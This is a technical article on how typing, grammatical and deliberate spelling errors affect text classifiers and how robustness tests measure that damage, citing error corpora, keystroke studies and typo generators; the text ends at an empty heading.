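# Grammar errors and deliberate typos as threats to text classifiers and as robustness tests

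## Errors in text and how classifiers are tested against them

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a set of categories. Spam filters separate wanted from unwanted email, moderation systems flag abusive posts, and sentiment classifiers label reviews as positive or negative. Writers make typos and grammatical mistakes, and sometimes misspell a word on purpose to evade a filter. Any of these errors can change the category that the classifier assigns, even where a reader would see no change of meaning. Researchers mainly measure the problem either by inserting errors like those people make and recording how much performance drops on average, or by searching for the error that does the most harm. The two methods often give very different figures for the same classifier, and it is not obvious which better predicts how reliable the classifier will be in use.

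Developers train a classifier on texts that people have already labelled. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The finished model usually computes a probability for each category and returns the most probable one. To test it, developers run it on labelled texts kept out of training and report its accuracy, the share of those texts for which the output matches the label. The training and test texts usually come from the same source, so if the training texts contain few errors, the test texts do too, and the accuracy figure doesn't show how well the classifier handles messier writing.

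In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) tested Laya, an openly released classifier that receives its list of categories with each request, after training it further on clean, lower-case requests to a voice assistant. Its accuracy on Portuguese requests fell modestly, from 97.3% on clean text to 94.4% when 10% of the words had typing errors. Brom also used clean text to set a confidence threshold meant to keep accuracy at 95% among the requests that the software handles without human review. For this version of Laya, the threshold failed in 11 of the 12 conditions with typing errors or mixed noise.

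Part of the reason is that most language models first split text into subword tokens, which are word pieces taken from a fixed list. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to make that list, repeatedly joins pieces that often occur side by side, so frequent words end up as one or two tokens and rare strings stay in fragments. "Terrible" might be a single token, while "terribel" might become "ter", "rib" and "el", a sequence that appeared rarely or never in the model's training data. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) compares BERT, a widely used model that takes subword tokens as input, with PIXEL, which takes an image of the text, partly because typing errors change how a model splits otherwise familiar words.

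### Three kinds of error

The review "The battery is terrible and the screen scratches easily" could be altered by a typing error, a grammatical error or a deliberate misspelling. A typing error is an unintended slip in a word the writer knows, such as a missing, doubled, swapped or neighbouring letter, as in "The battery is terribel." A grammatical error is a wrong word form, article, preposition, agreement or word order, as in "The battery are terrible and the screen scratch easily." A spelling checker would find nothing wrong with that sentence because every word is in the dictionary. A deliberate misspelling is one the writer makes on purpose and readers can still understand. An angry customer might write "terrrrrible" for emphasis, and one who suspects the shop of holding back harsh reviews might write "t3rrible".

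According to *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025), linguists customarily distinguish an error, which comes from not knowing the language well enough, from a mistake, which comes from tiredness or carelessness. A typing error is therefore a mistake, while a grammatical error can be either. Sperduti and Moreo point out that neither term accounts for intention. Sociolinguists instead speak of spelling variation, because an unusual spelling may express group identity or a dialect, or help the writer avoid censorship.

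The cause and intent of errors matter when testing a classifier because they determine which words the errors affect. Accidental errors occur more or less at random, while deliberate ones are concentrated in the words that carry the message, either to emphasize those words or to hide them from a filter. Lengthened words such as "goooood" appear in such regular contexts that models partly learn to treat them as signs of feeling, according to work that Sperduti and Moreo review.

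The cause of an error is not always clear from the finished text. "There" for "their" may be a slip, a gap in knowledge or the output of dictation software. *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions* (Desai, Tamilselvam and colleagues, 2020) classes it as a spelling error, though it could equally count as a grammatical one because the word is spelled correctly but used in the wrong place.

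### Where the errors come from and where they go

A robustness test needs a supply of errors. Natural errors, which are already present in text people have written, are the most realistic, but they are relatively infrequent, and a misspelled review usually has no corrected version. Without one, researchers cannot tell whether the classifier failed because of the misspelling or because careless writers also choose different words and subjects. To make the comparison fair, someone has to correct the text by hand.

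Hybrid errors avoid this problem. The researcher takes real errors from a collection and inserts them into other, clean text, choosing both the text and how often the errors appear. The clean version serves as the comparison. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) describes one such test, which used French and German errors from corrections in Wikipedia's edit histories and Czech errors from hand-corrected essays. Its title, like much of the earlier literature, uses "natural" for what Sperduti and Moreo call hybrid.

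Synthetic errors come from a program's rules. Desai and colleagues, for instance, drop a letter ("prblem"), strike a neighbouring key ("problrm"), exchange two adjacent letters ("liekly") or repeat one ("pproblem"). Such errors are easy to produce in any quantity. People also make all four of these typos, so the boundary between natural and synthetic errors is not sharp. A program can also copy human habits to some degree. *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (2021) notes that developers of grammar-correction systems typically estimate error statistics from collections of grammatical errors. A generator that follows such statistics produces text closer to real writing than one that picks letters at random. Natural and synthetic test sets differ mostly in how often each error occurs and in which words.

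The test designer also has to decide where the errors go, unless the test uses natural errors left where the writer put them. In random placement, a program picks words without checking the classifier's output, and the test measures average damage. In targeted placement, a search alters the input, checking the classifier's output as it goes, until the decision changes. The resulting input is called a targeted adversarial example. Both methods can use either real misspellings or errors generated by rules.

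Desai and colleagues tested whether the placement of errors matters by corrupting two versions of each test set with the same kinds of errors. In one version they corrupted randomly chosen words, and in the other they started with the words that mattered most to the classifier's decision, as estimated by a method called LIME. Accuracy generally dropped further in the second version. Their procedure falls between random placement and a true search, because it targets influential words but does not continue until the decision changes. Brom's search did continue, adding one at a time the typing error that most lowered the probability of the original decision. A single error changed the decision of the further-trained Laya on 27.5% of 200 Portuguese requests, compared with a loss of 2.9 points from random errors in 10% of the words. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the gap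 is far too large to be explained by that.

### Average-case and worst-case error

The two placements estimate two different quantities. Write $x$ for a text, $y$ for its correct category, $D$ for the population from which texts and their categories come (in practice, a test set) and $f(x)$ for the category that the classifier $f$ assigns. An alteration $e$ turns the text $x$ into the altered text $e(x)$, and $Q$ is a probability distribution over alterations: it fixes how likely each error is. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The average-case error is then

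$$R_{\text{avg}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}\;\mathbf{1}[f(e(x))\neq y],$$

the expected share of wrong decisions when errors arrive as $Q$ describes. For the other quantity, let $S(x)$ be the set of altered versions of $x$ that the test allows, for example all versions with at most one typing error per word. The worst-case error is

$$R_{\text{worst}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\max_{x'\in S(x)}\mathbf{1}[f(x')\neq y].$$

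The maximum equals 1 if any allowed version $x'$ is misclassified, so $R_{\text{worst}}$ is the share of texts with at least one such version.

Suppose that every review has 1,000 allowed versions, all equally likely, and that exactly one of them fools the classifier. The average-case error is then 0.1%, but the worst-case error is 100% because every review has a version that fools the classifier. The average-case error cannot exceed the worst-case error as long as every alteration that $Q$ can produce lies within $S(x)$. Beyond that, neither figure determines the other.

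Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, draw this distinction for image classifiers facing corruptions such as fog and blur. Their definition requires the distribution of corruptions, $Q$, to approximate real-world frequency, which is hard to achieve for text. Designers can set $Q$ freely. For example, the training noise in the 2019 translation work left each token clean with probability 60% and applied each of four letter operations with probability 10%. A different $Q$ gives a different average-case error for the same classifier, and the estimate predicts performance in use only to the extent that $Q$ resembles what users type.

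Worst-case accuracy is hard to measure because $S(x)$, the set of allowed versions of a text, is so large. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) allows an independent typing error in every word. If each word of a five-word sentence has 20 allowed misspellings besides its correct form, the sentence has $21^5$ versions, a little over four million, and every further word multiplies the number by 21. Trying them all is usually impractical, so researchers use a search that tries promising versions and stops when one fools the model. A successful search proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one may have missed versions that would have fooled the model. Jones and colleagues therefore stress that accuracy against such a search is only an upper bound on true worst-case accuracy.

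### Measures of damage

Studies report the harm in several ways. Accuracy loss, in percentage points, is accuracy before the alteration minus accuracy after it. Relative loss is that difference divided by the accuracy before the alteration. Attack success rate is the share of originally correctly classified texts that the classifier labels differently after the alteration. The counts below are invented.

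| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts tested | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct before | 900 | 600 |
| Correct before, wrong after | 120 | 90 |
| Wrong before, correct after | 30 | 20 |
| Correct after | 810 | 530 |
| Accuracy loss | 90 of 1,000 = 9.0 points | 70 of 1,000 = 7.0 points |
| Relative loss | 90 of 900 = 10.0% | 70 of 600 = 11.7% |
| Attack success rate | 120 of 900 = 13.3% | 90 of 600 = 15.0% |

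Accuracy loss is greater for A, but B does worse on the other two measures. All the figures are correct, but each measure has its own numerator or denominator, so the 10.0% for A can't be compared with the 7.0 points for B. Relative loss and attack success rate are equal when the attacker doesn't alter texts that the classifier already got wrong, because then no wrong answers become correct. Under random placement, some wrong answers do become correct, as the fourth row shows.

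Published figures also depend on whether a drop is given in relative terms or in raw points. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) tested chat models on arithmetic, coding and multiple-choice questions, and found that speech-style rewording lowered scores by an average of 9.7% in relative terms, or 6.2 raw points. The study also scored the same unaltered questions twice, and 7.5% of the answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right because of small irregularities in the computation. For systems that vary like this, a count of changed decisions means little without a similar repeat run on unaltered text.

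The error rate also needs a unit. In a sentence of ten five-letter words, one wrong letter in each of two words is an error rate of 20% by words and 4% by characters. Even with a unit, the rate doesn't show how the errors are spread, which also affects how much harm they do. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026) reports a test on transcribed Greek papyri in which 20% of the characters were wrong. A classifier based on counts of short letter sequences scored 0.828 out of 1 at recognising the type of document when the errors came in runs of two to four letters, but 0.678 when they were scattered, since scattered errors affect more words. Hu and colleagues found the reverse in their chat models, where three edits in each of 20% of the words did about twice the damage of one edit in each of 50%, although the total number of edits was similar. They suggest, as one explanation, that a reader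 can still use context to make out a word with one wrong letter but not a word with three. Which pattern does more harm seems to depend on the system and the task.

### Label preservation

Both formulas compare the decision on the altered text with $y$, the correct category of the original. This comparison is valid only if $y$ is still correct after the alteration, a condition known as label preservation. Changing one letter can turn "The screen is not bad" into "The screen is now bad". A classifier that then moves the review from positive to negative is correct, but a test that kept the old label would record a failure. If $S(x)$ contains such texts, the search tends to find them, because it looks for changed decisions without checking whether the correct category has also changed.

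Researchers who alter a text usually preserve its meaning so that the correct label stays the same. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give an exception in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. They hold that a misspelled word keeps its meaning as long as readers can restore the intended word. Readers cannot always do this, because, as Jones and colleagues point out, "aut" could be a misspelling of "at" or "aunt".

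The surest way to check whether an altered text keeps its label is to ask people. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), participants judged the sentiment of texts altered by nine attacks that replace words. They gave the dataset's label to 88.78% of the originals but only 71.86% of the altered texts, which suggests that roughly one altered text in six had lost its label or become too unclear to judge. The test set *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) includes an altered text only if at least four of five people agree on its label and that label matches the original.

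Requiring altered text to keep its meaning and stay grammatical can greatly change a test's result. Morris and colleagues took an attack that swaps words for supposed synonyms and tightened its limits on meaning and grammar until human judges accepted the output. The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Results for ordinary typing errors appear to depend less on such requirements. Hu and colleagues kept numbers unchanged and had a language model judge whether each altered question kept its meaning. Counting only the questions that passed reduced the relative loss from neighbouring-key errors from 5.0% to 4.6%, and the loss from a rewrite that compressed the question from 24.1% to 14.9%.

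## Natural errors in corpora, typing records and uncorrected text

A test designer who wants a realistic $Q$, the distribution of errors behind the average-case figure, has to estimate it from what people write. Marked essays, keystroke logs and document edit histories each provide part of the evidence. Their error rates are hard to compare, partly because they are based on different counts and partly because only some writers had a chance to correct themselves.

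### Errors in student essays

The NUS Corpus of Learner English (NUCLE) contains 1,414 essays that undergraduates at the National University of Singapore wrote in courses for students who need support with academic English. Dahlmeier, Ng and Wu (2013), in *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of Learner English*, describe how ten English instructors marked the errors, labelled each error with one of 27 tags and typed in a correction. The corpus has 59,871 sentences and about 1.22 million words, in which the instructors marked 46,597 errors, or 3.82 per 100 words. The students wrote at home and could run a spelling checker before handing in their essays.

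Yin, Long and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors*, give a higher figure for the same corpus, about 6% of words. The two figures may differ because they use different units. One marked error can cover several words, and the figures would agree if the average error covered about 1.6 words. Neither figure measures only grammatical errors, since the 27 tags also cover informal tone, unexplained acronyms and poor citation practice.

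Many of the errors marked in NUCLE involve small function words. The most frequent tag, with 15.7% of all marked errors, covers wrong collocations, idioms and prepositions, and most of these are preposition errors. Redundant words, many of them unnecessary articles, make up 13.7%, and missing or wrong articles and other determiners make up 12.9%. A single tag covers spelling, typing errors, punctuation and capital letters, and accounts for only 7.1% of the errors, or about 0.27 per 100 words. NUCLE is therefore a good source of grammatical errors but not of typos. Dahlmeier and colleagues note that a set of essays from a Cambridge English examination has a higher density of errors, especially spelling errors. They think the most likely reason is that those candidates had no chance to check their spelling, though weaker English could also explain it.

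The errors are spread unevenly across sentences, which the average rate does not show. The table compares the marked sentences in NUCLE with what a program would produce by scattering the same number of errors independently over sentences of equal length (a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.77 errors per sentence).

| Errors in the sentence | Share of sentences in NUCLE | Share under independent scattering |
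|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 46.4% |
| One | 20.5% | 35.6% |
| Two | 10.7% | 13.7% |
| More than two | 11.2% | 4.3% |

Real sentences are more often error-free than sentences with scattered errors, and more than twice as often badly damaged. Some of the difference arises because real sentences vary in length, but errors are also concentrated in particular essays. The most common number of errors in an essay is 15, while 32 essays have more than 100 and one has 194. Dahlmeier and colleagues suggest that a learner who has made many mistakes is likely to make more, for instance by repeating a systematic one. A robustness test that spreads errors evenly at the average rate will include few texts like those of the weakest writers, on which a classifier seems most likely to fail.

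The totals are also less certain than they look, because instructors disagree about what counts as an error. In a pilot study, three instructors marked 96 essays, with two of them marking each essay independently. Their agreement on whether a word was wrong averaged only 0.39 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In "This phenomenon opposes the real", for example, two instructors changed "real" to "reality", but only one deleted "the". Where both had marked a word, they agreed somewhat better on the type of error (0.55). The budget covered only one marking of the main corpus, and different instructors might well have found a different error rate.

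### Slips at the keyboard

Researchers still describe typing errors much as Damerau did in *A technique for computer detection and correction of spelling errors* (1964). His program took each word missing from a dictionary and assumed it had at most one error: a wrong letter, a missing letter, an extra letter or a swapped pair. In a trial on garbled text, it identified the intended word for over 95% of errors of these types. That figure measures how well the method corrects errors, not how often people make each one. The method also misses typos that produce another dictionary word, such as "form" for "from". Programs that generate synthetic typos mostly use the same four operations.

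Error frequencies come from recordings of people's keystrokes. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) reports on 168,960 volunteers who each copied 15 English sentences on a physical keyboard, as quickly and accurately as they could. They were free to correct their mistakes, and most did. On average, 6.3% of their key presses were Backspace or Delete, and 1.17% of characters in the submitted text were still wrong. Nine in ten participants left fewer than 2.66% of characters wrong.

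Most robustness tests state error rates per word, so the 1.17% character error rate needs converting. If character errors were independent, they would affect $1-(1-0.0117)^5$, or about 5.7%, of five-letter words. The true share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster. For example, the measure counts a swapped pair of letters as two errors and a forgotten word as one error per letter.

People make considerably more typing errors than they leave in the text. In a sample of 783 participants, Dhakal and colleagues also counted errors that the typist later corrected. The rates were 1.65% for substituted letters, 0.80% for omitted letters and 0.67% for inserted letters, or about 3.1% in all. If errors are again assumed to be independent, someone typing at this rate without making corrections would get about 15% of five-letter words wrong. Earlier experiments, in which typists were told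 not to correct their mistakes, found error rates between 1.0% and 3.2%. The error rate therefore depends heavily on whether the writer can use Backspace, and a test should match the conditions its users work under.

The mix of errors also varies with skill. The slowest tenth of typists substituted a wrong letter more than four times as often as the fastest tenth (3.72% against 0.84%), while their rates of inserted letters were much closer (0.80% against 0.50%). Older studies of trained typists found more insertions and omissions than substitutions, the opposite of what Dhakal and colleagues found. A typo generator that makes every type of error equally likely therefore matches none of these groups well.

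The volunteers came from a website for people who want to test and improve their typing. Most were young and lived in the United States, and 72% had taken a typing course. They copied text with the correct spelling in front of them, whereas someone composing a complaint has to remember how to spell "accommodate" and choose between "their" and "there". The study therefore probably undercounts errors that come from not knowing the right spelling or word. Phone keyboards, with smaller keys and automatic correction, may well produce a different mix of errors.

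### Edited and unedited writing

Students and volunteers in typing tests don't write quite like the people whose messages a classifier sorts. Sperduti and Moreo describe a comparison by Baldwin and colleagues (2013) that comes closer to those messages. It covered tweets, comments, forums, blogs, Wikipedia articles and documents from the British National Corpus, a large collection of mostly edited English. The more carefully edited sources had longer words and sentences and a smaller share of words missing from a dictionary.

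That share is only a proxy for the error rate, because dictionaries also lack surnames, product names and new slang, while a dictionary check misses grammatical errors and slips like "form" for "from". Baldwin and colleagues' other comparison is more relevant to classifiers. They trained language models on one kind of text and measured how well the models predicted another. A model trained on tweets predicted forum and blog text much better than Wikipedia articles. Text that is unusual compared with encyclopedia entries can be ordinary compared with social media posts, so the harm an error does depends partly on the model's training data.

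Wikipedia's edit histories are a source of hybrid errors, but they are less useful for estimating how often errors occur. They leave out slips that writers fixed before saving the page and errors that no later editor noticed. Editors are also more likely to notice an obvious misspelling than a wrong preposition.

### Topic classification of noisy documents

*How Much Noise in Text is too Much* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2007), an early study, tested classifiers both on text as people typed it and on synthetic typos. It used two standard methods that treat a document as an unordered collection of words. Naive Bayes combines the evidence that each word gives for each category, and the support vector machine (SVM) learns a weight for each word.

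For the synthetic part, they wrote SpellMess, a program that inserted, deleted, swapped, doubled or substituted letters in a chosen share of words. Its substitutions favoured neighbouring keys. They applied it to two versions of a set of Reuters newswire articles, one with 10 topics and one with 90. In one experiment, they trained the classifiers on clean articles and tested them on misspelled ones. In the other, the training articles also contained misspellings. The table gives the accuracy of the SVM.

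| Words misspelled | 10 topics, clean training text | 10 topics, misspelled training text | 90 topics, clean training text | 90 topics, misspelled training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2% | 86.2% | 85.6% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 85.1% | 86.4% | 82.9% | 82.5% |
| 70% | 81.4% | 84.8% | 77.7% | 79.0% |
| 100% | 39.3% | 83.5% | 38.3% | 75.9% |

The SVM trained on clean articles lost 1.1 points on 10 topics and 2.7 points on 90 topics when 40% of the words were misspelled. It lost much more only when every word contained an error. A related test on 200 articles used speech recognition errors instead of typing errors. The accuracy of naive Bayes fell only slightly, even though the transcripts had a word error rate of about 67%.

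Repetition within a document accounts for much of this. If a word that indicates the topic, such as "wheat", appears $n$ times in an article and each appearance has a 40% chance of being misspelled, at least one is spelled correctly with probability $1-0.4^n$. That is 60% for one appearance, 94% for three and 99% for five. Most news articles also contain several such words. At a rate of 100%, every appearance is misspelled, which fits the collapse in the last row. When Agarwal and colleagues corrupted 40% of the training text, eight of the ten words that had carried the most information about the topic remained in the top ten.

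By the same arithmetic, short texts have much less protection, because a one-line request may name its subject only once. With typing errors in 10% of the words, the Laya classifier lost more accuracy on short requests than the SVM lost on the 10-topic articles with errors in 40%. The two systems differ in many other ways, including how they process words, so length may not be the whole reason. Still, it would be unwise to assume that the reassuring result for news holds for chat messages or search queries.

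Agarwal and colleagues studied natural errors in text from customer-service centres. Telephone agents had typed summaries of about 25,000 calls under great time pressure, with many misspellings and abbreviations such as "RECD" for "received". The other texts were customers' feedback forms for three businesses and customers' emails to a financial company. The SVM sorted the call summaries into 7 broad categories with 88.3% accuracy. Its accuracy was 65.6% over 50 categories on the emails, which the researchers considered the cleanest of these texts, and between 47.8% and 59.1% on the three sets of feedback forms.

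The categories seem to have caused more difficulty than misspellings did, since the hurried summaries did not have the worst results. In one business, two experts assigned categories to 200 feedback forms and did so again a week later. In a statistical test, the results were not reproducible 53% of the time, and the same expert failed to repeat the earlier choice 35% of the time. Even if the spelling is clean, no classifier can score well against labels that experts cannot reproduce.

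This study shows that a classifier can reach high accuracy on very untidy text if its training text is untidy in the same way. Sperduti and Moreo report that the study's classifiers did better on natural errors than on synthetic ones, but the accuracies above are not enough to establish that. The call summaries, emails and news articles differ in length, subject, number of categories and label quality, and nobody corrected the call summaries to see how much accuracy would rise.

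*Training and Prediction Data Discrepancies* (2018) points out that Agarwal and colleagues give no results for classifiers trained on noisy text and then tested on clean text. A company meets this situation when it trains a classifier on years of hastily typed records and later introduces a form that checks spelling.

### Questions retyped without corrections

Ravichander and colleagues (2021) obtained natural errors paired with clean text. According to Sperduti and Moreo, people retyped questions from an existing test set and could not correct their mistakes. The original question then served as the comparison, with the same subject, wording and correct answer.

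The task was question answering, in which a system finds the answer to a question in a passage, so the results do not directly measure classification. All four models tested, including BERT and its successor RoBERTa, did noticeably worse on the retyped questions. Synthetic errors lowered their F1 scores, which measure word overlap between the system's answer and the correct one, by 6.1 to 11.7 points. On average, synthetic errors did slightly more harm than natural ones. The most harmful natural errors came from a parallel test in which people read the questions aloud and speech recognition software transcribed them.

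The ban on corrections makes this a stricter test than the name "natural" suggests. Based on the keystroke data, people who cannot correct their typing make errors in perhaps 15% of words, well above the rate in the messages they would normally send. A classifier used on messages that writers have already corrected should therefore have fewer errors to handle than these models did. The ban is realistic for live chat or search boxes, where people often press Enter without checking what they typed.

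### Why synthetic errors often do more damage

In machine-translation tests by Belinkov and Bisk (2018), which Sperduti and Moreo also describe, hybrid errors likewise did less harm than synthetic ones. Researchers have offered or implied several reasons for this, some better supported than others.

The simplest explanation for the gap is that synthetic tests often use more errors. NUCLE has about 4 marked errors per 100 words, and volunteers who could correct themselves probably left errors in fewer than 6% of words, whereas the synthetic tests described so far often alter between 10% and 40%. Even when Yin and colleagues drew grammatical errors at random to match the types in NUCLE, they altered between 12.5% and 14.5% of the words, at least double their own estimate for the corpus. The error rate must explain part of the gap wherever a synthetic test has more errors than people make, but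 it cannot explain a gap between two tests with the same rate.

A second reason is that people tend to repeat the same abbreviations and misspellings. Agarwal and colleagues observed that agents and customers used standard abbreviations and made common spelling mistakes, while the researchers' program added errors at random. If "recd" appears in hundreds of training examples, a classifier can learn it like any other word. A random generator might turn "received" into a different string each time, and most of those strings would not be in the training data.

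The experiment with misspelled training text offers a partial test of this idea. With an error in every word, training on similarly misspelled articles raised the SVM's accuracy on 10 topics from 39.3% to 83.5%. Short words have few possible misspellings, so even a random generator repeats them, and strings such as "teh" and "cst" had become some of the most informative features. Classifiers can therefore learn from errors that recur. At the more plausible error rate of 40%, however, the misspelled training text raised the SVM's accuracy by 1.3 points on 10 topics and lowered it by 0.4 on 90, and naive Bayes generally did slightly worse with it. Familiarity with the errors therefore seems to matter most when few correctly spelled words remain.

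Repeated habits help only a classifier whose training text contains them. A company that trains on edited product descriptions and then sorts customers' messages would benefit little from customers all abbreviating "delivery" in the same way. Models like BERT are pretrained on large amounts of text and may have learned common misspellings from it, which would help with "recieve" but not with shorthand used only in one call centre.

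To separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of the kinds of errors people make, researchers would have to make two versions of each text, with the same words misspelled in both. One version would use misspellings that people have made of those words, and the other would use synthetic ones. Both versions would then have the same number of errors, in the same positions, and the same correct labels. Without that control, the finding that natural errors do less harm may reflect how particular tests were set up more than the errors themselves.

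### The cost of a clean twin

Natural errors in a classifier's own incoming messages would give the most direct evidence of its reliability in use, but correcting the messages for comparison takes a lot of work. Ten instructors took from October 2009 to April 2010 to mark the essays in NUCLE, even though they marked each essay only once. Correction can also remove useful information. Sperduti and Moreo point out that standardising text can remove traces of dialect that help with a task, and that "labor" and "labour" have no single standard form. Correcting "terrrrrible" to "terrible" likewise removes emphasis that may help a sentiment classifier.

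When natural errors are rare, researchers need more corrected pairs to measure their effect, which makes a study more expensive. Suppose that natural errors turn a correct decision into a wrong one in 1% of messages and never do the reverse. A set of 1,000 corrected pairs would then contain about 10 such cases, but chance alone could easily put the count anywhere from 4 to 16, and the estimated loss of accuracy anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points. Narrowing that range to between 0.9 and 1.1 points would take close to 40,000 pairs. With synthetic errors, a program can raise the error rate until the effect is easy to see, but the test then becomes less like the conditions of use.

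An average over all writers can also hide which of them are most affected. The slowest typists in the keystroke study left two and a half times as many wrong characters as the fastest, and a few students in NUCLE made several times as many errors as the typical student. A classifier could lose less than a percentage point of accuracy overall and still fail often for people who write in a second language or type with difficulty. To detect this, a test set has to record who wrote each text and include enough of these writers to measure their results separately.

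## Experiments that insert typing errors at random

Inserting errors at random avoids the work of correcting natural errors by hand. A program adds errors to a clean, labelled text, so the original serves as the comparison and its label also applies to the altered version. The method is also cheap. Brom paid 31 US cents for 19,000 calls to a commercial classifier. Published performance losses range from about one percentage point to more than 30, partly because the programs insert errors in different ways.

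### How a typo generator works

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, describe a generator called MulTypo. Suppose it has to corrupt 20% of the words in the request "please cancel my order today".

MulTypo multiplies the rate by the number of words and rounds the result, which gives one error for these five words. At a rate of 10%, a four-word message would get no errors, because 0.4 rounds to zero. The program then picks a word at random, with probability proportional to the square root of its length, because people mistype longer words more often. "Cancel" has a 22.7% chance and "my" has 13.1%. It then picks a random position within the word, favouring the middle and the end, where typists make more of their errors.

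Next the program draws one of four operations: deleting the letter, adding an extra one after it, replacing it with a neighbour on the keyboard, or swapping it with an adjacent letter. It swaps two letters only if a trained typist would use different hands for them, since such swaps often happen when the hands get out of step. It can therefore turn "cancel" into "cancle" but not "order" into "oredr", because the left hand types both "d" and "e". To add another error, it halves the weight of the word it has just altered and draws again, which spreads the errors over the text.

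MulTypo does not alter numbers, including words such as "hundred", because doing so could change the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues accept that this makes the errors slightly less realistic. For all other words, the tester assumes that the original category still applies. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, checked a similar assumption by showing 20 people original texts beside versions with typos or small changes such as a repeated word. The participants found 94% of the altered texts understandable and unchanged in meaning. The remaining 6% could account for much of a measured loss of two or three points.

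A careful tester repeats the whole procedure with several seeds, the numbers that start the random draws, because a different seed puts the errors in different words. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the classifier gets text $i$ wrong when errors arrive as $Q$ describes. With $n$ texts and $k$ seeds, the variance of the estimated average-case error is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{n}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{nk}.$$

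More seeds reduce only the second term. Suppose the classifier gets one text in ten wrong half the time and never fails on the rest, so its average-case error is 5%. With 1,000 texts, the standard error is 0.69 percentage points for one seed and 0.50 for ten. Reducing it below 0.47 requires more texts, however many seeds the tester uses.

### Keyboards, languages and realism

MulTypo covers 12 languages, each with its own keyboard layout. A German typist who misses "t" may hit "z", where an English typist would hit "y". The program does not handle Chinese, whose writers usually type a phonetic spelling and then choose characters. It models only physical keyboards, so it does not reproduce the wrong words that a phone's autocorrect inserts.

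Zhao and colleagues asked people whether the errors looked real. For each language they corrupted 15 sentences with MulTypo and 15 with a simpler program that ignores the keyboard layout, and at least 15 people marked the typos in each sentence as natural or unnatural. English raters judged the typos natural in an average of 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences and 4.8 of the others. The published table covers 12 languages, although the description of the study mentions only seven. MulTypo did significantly better in every language in the table except Arabic. The raters saw no real typos, so the scores don't show how close MulTypo comes to human typing. Two-thirds of the sentences had a typo rate of 40% or 70%, and few people would send text with that many errors.

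Another test compared the two generators with real errors from Wikipedia's edit history, using a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, in four languages. All three sources of error had the same nominal rate, so the test comes close to the comparison missing from research on natural errors. With errors in 10% of the words, the Wikipedia errors did less harm than the layout-blind typos on three of five tasks and more on the other two. At 70% they did more harm on four of the five, so real errors were not consistently milder. The Wikipedia collection also includes edits that replace a word with one of a different meaning, so these results may overstate the harm of ordinary misspellings.

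MulTypo's errors did the least harm in 12 of the 15 comparisons, although Zhao and colleagues say their effect generally fell between those of the other two methods. The gap was widest in arithmetic. With errors in 70% of the words, the model scored 38.8 with MulTypo's errors, 16.4 with Wikipedia errors and 12.0 with layout-blind typos. MulTypo's rule that protects numbers may explain part of the gap, if the other two methods lacked it.

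### Early results with BERT and RoBERTa

Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020) were building a WhatsApp system to screen job applicants, whose answers contained many typos from phone keypads. In *Noisy Text Data*, they tested BERT on two standard sets of film reviews, IMDB (full reviews) and SST-2 (single sentences). They inserted errors only by replacing randomly chosen characters with neighbours on the keyboard. They reported F1, which here combines the share of the classifier's positive verdicts that are right with the share of positive reviews that it finds.

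With 5% of characters replaced, F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.79 on IMDB and from 0.89 to 0.80 on SST-2. With 10% replaced, it fell to 0.62 on IMDB and 0.70 on SST-2. If the replacements are independent, these rates affect about 23% and 41% of five-letter words.

Kumar and colleagues added the errors before dividing the data into training and test texts, so BERT was trained on reviews as noisy as those in the test. The drop in performance therefore doesn't come from training on clean text and testing on text with typos. Performance also fell more on the full reviews than on the single sentences, although repetition should have protected the full reviews, as it seems to have protected news articles in the 2007 tests by Agarwal and colleagues. BERT reads at most 512 tokens, and misspelled words usually break into more tokens, so the ends of some long reviews may have been cut off. That would explain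 the larger drop on full reviews, but nobody appears to have tested this explanation on these data.

Moradi and Samwald altered at most one word per text in their main experiment. In one of their tasks, TREC, a classifier assigns a short question to one of 50 types, such as a distance or a place. RoBERTa scored 93.1 on the clean questions. One random letter error lowered its score to between 76.3 and 80.8, depending on the type of error. One misspelling from Wikipedia's list of common misspellings lowered it to 60.5, a relative loss of 35%.

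The loss of about a third therefore comes from hybrid errors. Random letter changes did roughly half as much damage. Most other comparisons found synthetic errors at least as harmful as hybrid ones. The choice of words may matter here, because the program could alter only words on the list, and those words may carry more of a question's meaning than words drawn at random.

The results for several errors are harder to explain. Averaged over all the character-level changes, which included changes of letter case, one alteration per question lowered RoBERTa's score by 17.1 points, but allowing up to four lowered it by only 18.9. If each alteration had the same independent chance of spoiling a correct answer, four would have lowered it by about 52 points. Perhaps almost any change makes RoBERTa fail on a certain group of questions, while few changes affect the rest. Or the altered test sets may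 have differed from the clean one in some way besides the errors. Either way, multiplying the one-error figure would not correctly predict the effect of several errors.

### Newer language models

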